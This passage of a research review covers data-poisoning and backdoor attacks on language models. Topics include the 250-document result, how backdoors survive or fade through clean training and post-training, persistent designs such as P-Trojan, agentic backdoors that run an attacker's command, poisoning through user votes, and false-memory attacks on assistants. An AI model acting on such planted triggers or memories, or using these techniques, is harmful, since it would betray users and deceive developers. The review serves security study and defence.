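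Ten identical copies of a description raised the probabilities more than ten paraphrases did, but the gain usually faded faster. For exact sentences in the 7-billion-parameter model, at the middle of the three stages tested, the decay constant was 0.25 for copies and 0.21 for paraphrases. After 2,000 steps, the gains were similar. This is compatible with Jagielski and colleagues' finding that repetition helps, because they compared many repetitions with few, whereas Chang and colleagues compared two ways of repeating a fact ten times. Smaller training batches also sped up forgetting.

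### Which attacks survive post-training

These experiments measured traces of single examples, but an attacker needs the model to keep a behaviour through later training. Zhang and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. They poisoned 0.1% of the tokens to achieve one of four goals, then put every model through instruction tuning and preference training on clean data.

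| Attacker's goal | Trigger needed? | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Produce gibberish | Yes | Gibberish in up to 100% of answers |
| Repeat the private text in a prompt | Yes | Models above 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent difference from clean models |
| Prefer a chosen product or false fact | No | Consistent bias towards the attacker's choice |

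Zhang and colleagues count an attack as persistent if it has any measurable effect compared with a clean model, a much weaker standard than the 50% threshold in most studies of lifespan. They also had no success rates from before post-training for most of the attacks, so they could measure the effect that remained but not how much it had faded.

The gibberish attack still worked with only 0.001% of the tokens poisoned, or one in 100,000. It was about as strong at 0.01% as at 0.1%. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced no more gibberish than clean ones, so ordinary tests wouldn't have revealed the backdoor.

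The attack on safety training didn't achieve the attacker's goal, but the poisoned models often wrote incoherent text when the trigger followed a harmful request, which clean models didn't. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have had too little pre-training to learn a more complex behaviour. If so, a more capable model might keep this backdoor.

### The 250-document result

If an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data, a larger dataset requires more poison. For example, 0.1% of a trillion tokens is a billion tokens. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger models need more poison. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, mostly on about 20 tokens per parameter. The poison taught the models to produce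 gibberish after a trigger.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

The result is surprising given how models forget facts. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model can't learn a fact if it forgets each exposure before the next one. If the 250 documents were spread evenly, the smallest model would be trained on one about every 48 million tokens, and the largest on one about every billion. The longer gaps made no clear difference. Larger models may compensate by learning more from each document, as the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model did from each exposure to a fact.

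Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they poisoned the fine-tuning data of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already completed post-training. This backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests. According to a formula they fitted to the results, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% success rate only from about 30 to 34. They warn that other formulas could also fit the data.

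These results don't show that a backdoor lasts, because Souly and colleagues placed the 250 documents at random throughout pre-training. On average, the last one appeared with only 0.4% of the run left. The attack worked despite the clean data mixed in with the poison, but the experiment barely tested whether a backdoor survives the long period of clean training that follows a one-shot attack.

The choice of gibberish as the backdoor's output also limits what the result shows about harm. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it during pre-training. A model that hasn't yet learned to refuse harmful requests complies with or without a trigger, so a backdoor that makes it comply can't be measured until after safety training. A few documents can link a trigger to an abnormal output and make a model useless for some inputs, but the experiment doesn't show that the same number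 could make a model write insecure code or help with a crime.

### What clean training did to the backdoor

Souly and colleagues measured persistence with a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German after the trigger. They planted it in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, about halfway through its original pre-training. Once the attack success rate was close to 100%, they continued training on clean data for at least 1,700 steps.

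The backdoors' success rate declined slowly, at a speed that depended on how Souly and colleagues had mixed the poisoned and clean data. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps, so which one lasts longer depends on the threshold for survival and on when the measurement stops. With only three mixtures to compare, the researchers draw no conclusion about which kind makes a backdoor last longest.

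In another test, they inserted five fully poisoned batches about a thousand batches before the end of a 143,000-batch pre-training run. Over the remaining clean batches, the success rate fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, the same pattern that Chang and colleagues found for facts. Because the test covered only about a thousand steps after the poisoning, it is weak evidence about what happens after a million.

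Clean fine-tuning had a stronger effect. When Llama trained on all the poisoned examples first and then on harmless requests, the attack's success rate fell almost to zero after 100,000 clean examples, however many poisoned examples it had seen.

Training aimed at the planted behaviour weakened it even faster. Souly and colleagues simulated safety training for the language-switching backdoor by teaching models to answer German questions in English. With 2,000 such examples, the backdoor's success rate in Pythia dropped almost to zero. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial model they had poisoned through fine-tuning, 100 examples brought it below 30%. They didn't put the 250-document models through realistic post-training, so it is still unknown whether those backdoors would survive it.

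### Why a rare trigger meets little correction

Clean training doesn't have to contain the trigger to weaken a backdoor. One clean update changes the loss on the backdoored examples by approximately

−η · (g_backdoor · g_clean)

Here η is the learning rate, and the two gradients point in the directions in which the backdoor loss and the clean loss grow fastest. A clean-training update weakens the backdoor if the gradients point in opposite directions, leaves it almost unchanged if they are perpendicular, and strengthens it if they are aligned.

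The two gradients have little in common when the trigger is rare. As in federated word prediction, clean text corrects a token's input embedding only if the text contains that token. A string that nobody else writes is therefore like a direction that new data don't constrain.

But clean data can correct the behaviour the attacker taught without containing the trigger. Safety training includes many harmful requests followed by refusals, which differ from the poisoned examples only in the trigger and the answer. This may be why the attack on safety training failed while the gibberish attack survived, since developers have no reason to include thousands of examples that discourage random characters. The simulated safety training for Pythia also trained directly against the behaviour.

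The backdoor and ordinary language depend on many of the same weights, so training on even unrelated clean data can gradually weaken the backdoor. The Llama backdoor faded almost completely during training on harmless requests, which contained neither the trigger nor the planted behaviour. A rare trigger therefore slows the decay but doesn't prevent it.

The product preferences and false facts that Zhang and colleagues planted had no trigger, yet they persisted. Post-training data may contain little about which of two printers is better. The measure was also sensitive because it compared the probabilities of two given answers, so a small shift could count as a success even if the model would have written something else.

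### Backdoors under repeated fine-tuning

More recent attacks are explicitly designed to persist. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* describes P-Trojan, an attack for someone who plants a backdoor before a model's release and can't influence or foresee the fine-tuning that follows. It is meant to align the backdoor's gradient with that of a legitimate task, so that training that preserves the model's performance on the task also preserves the backdoor. The attack remained highly successful even when users fine-tuned the model on several other tasks.

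As the arguments about image classifiers suggested, methods that reduce forgetting made the backdoor more persistent, as long as the model stayed good at the original task. An attacker who can't predict future tasks can still predict that the operator will want to preserve old skills, which partly makes up for not knowing those tasks.

Reinforcement learning doesn't reliably remove backdoors either. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) cites *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, in which a backdoor for writing vulnerable code stayed active through reinforcement learning for safety. However, Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoor after pre-training, by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data. Few outside attackers would have the access to do this.

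A study from October 2026 followed pre-training poison through a complete training process for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using tools. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion tokens. Their goal was an agent that would run a command of the attacker's choice on the user's computer. All later training was clean and consisted of instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The final success rates for the strongest version of the attack were:

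| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary text as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These rates count a request as a success if the agent ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts. If every request were equally likely to succeed, a rate of 92.7% would mean about 8% per attempt, and 10.5% would mean about 0.35%. Hu and colleagues argue the measure is appropriate because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The rates aren't comparable with those in most other studies, which are based on single answers.

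The backdoor hardly faded during post-training. With ordinary text as the trigger, the attack's success rate on the largest model was 92.0% after instruction tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The rate was low before instruction tuning because the model hadn't yet learned the chat format. Clean training thus revealed the backdoor, and a developer who tested the model only after pre-training could have concluded that the attack had failed.

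The rare string did much worse than ordinary text, but apparently not because it faded faster. Its success rate was already only 13.1% after instruction tuning, and it was 10.5% at the end. A trigger that clean data never correct is of little use if the model hasn't learned to act on it. The tests also differed in where the trigger appeared, with the ordinary text in the user's own request and the rare string in material attached to an unrelated task.

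Less poison weakened the attack sharply. In single runs of the largest model with the rare string, the final success rate was 20.0% with 0.1% poison, 0.8% with 0.01% and 1.4% with 0.0005%. Hu and colleagues attribute the slight rise at the smallest dose to chance. That dose was about 2,500 documents, ten times as many as in the gibberish experiments, but it had far less effect. This suggests that 250 documents may not be enough for more complex behaviour.

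Hu and colleagues also cite Souly and colleagues as evidence that pre-training poison survives instruction and preference training. But Souly and colleagues found that simulated safety training nearly removed their backdoor, and left tests of realistic post-training to future work.

Success rates rose with model size in every version of the attack, up to 4 billion parameters. Today's leading commercial models are far larger, and many go through an extra stage of training on high-quality data between pre-training and post-training. Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but they couldn't test this.

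### Poison through user feedback

An attacker who waits until a model is in use doesn't have to predict its post-training. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that when a model learns from upvotes and downvotes, one ordinary user could change its behaviour for everyone with only prompts and votes. The changes included new false facts, a tendency to write insecure code, and plausible but false financial news.

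These results show that preference training can change what a model treats as true as well as its style. They also weaken the assumption that the later stages of training are safe because developers curate the data. The attacker can see the current model and vote again after an update, so wrongly guessing how the model will change sets the attack back much less than it does in pre-training.

Whether honest feedback would repair the damage depends partly on what users ask. If thousands of people ask about a false financial story, many may downvote the model's answer. Almost nobody will ask about an obscure invented fact, so it will get as little correction as a rare trigger. Feedback also covers only the answers the model gives, as with a bandit learner.

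### Written memory doesn't fade with use

Many AI assistants also store text notes about their users and retrieve relevant ones in later conversations. These notes are state, not parameters. A note keeps its exact wording until someone deletes it or the system rewrites or displaces it. Clean conversations don't gradually weaken it, as they would a small shift in a weight or in a node's memory vector.

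How long a poisoned note stays therefore depends on the rules for managing the memory. Suppose an assistant can hold 100 notes. If each new note replaces the oldest one, a poisoned note will be gone after 100 new ones. If each new note replaces a random one, the poisoned note has a 37% chance of surviving that long. If the system never discards notes marked as important, a poisoned note marked that way could stay indefinitely.

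Here the attacker doesn't know what the user will discuss in future conversations, and a note has no effect unless the assistant retrieves it. But the note can stay dormant until then. If each conversation has a 5% chance of bringing it up, the chance that it appears at least once in 40 conversations is 87%. A backdoor in the weights, by contrast, can fade during each of 40 clean updates.

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of attack. The attacker controls a document, web page or code repository that the assistant reads, and uses it to try to make the assistant store a false memory about the user. The attack works only if the assistant writes the memory, retrieves it in a later conversation, and acts on it.

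The assistants stored the false memory in up to 99.8% of cases with GPT-5.5 and 95% with Kimi-K2.6. After retrieving it, they took the attacker's intended action in 60% to 89% of evaluations, depending on the model. That range excludes conversations in which they didn't retrieve the memory. If an assistant stored nearly every false memory but retrieved it in only half of later conversations, it would act on the memory in about 30% to 45% of those conversations.

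Ordinary upkeep of the memory may not remove the poison. *MemPoison* (2026) tested another attack after 10 to 40 rounds of harmless dialogue, during which the system merged, updated or discarded memories. The attack success rate stayed high in all three cases. But merging memories by summarising them distorted legitimate information, which lowered the system's accuracy on ordinary tasks from 0.93 to 0.81.

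Deleting the original note may also not be enough, because the assistant can copy its content into new notes. For each later session in which the agent retrieves poison, *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on agents' memory, records whether the poison comes from the original entries, from entries created since, or from both. If the shares were 50%, 20% and 30%, deleting the original entries would stop the poison in only half of those sessions, because the agent would still retrieve a copy in the other half.
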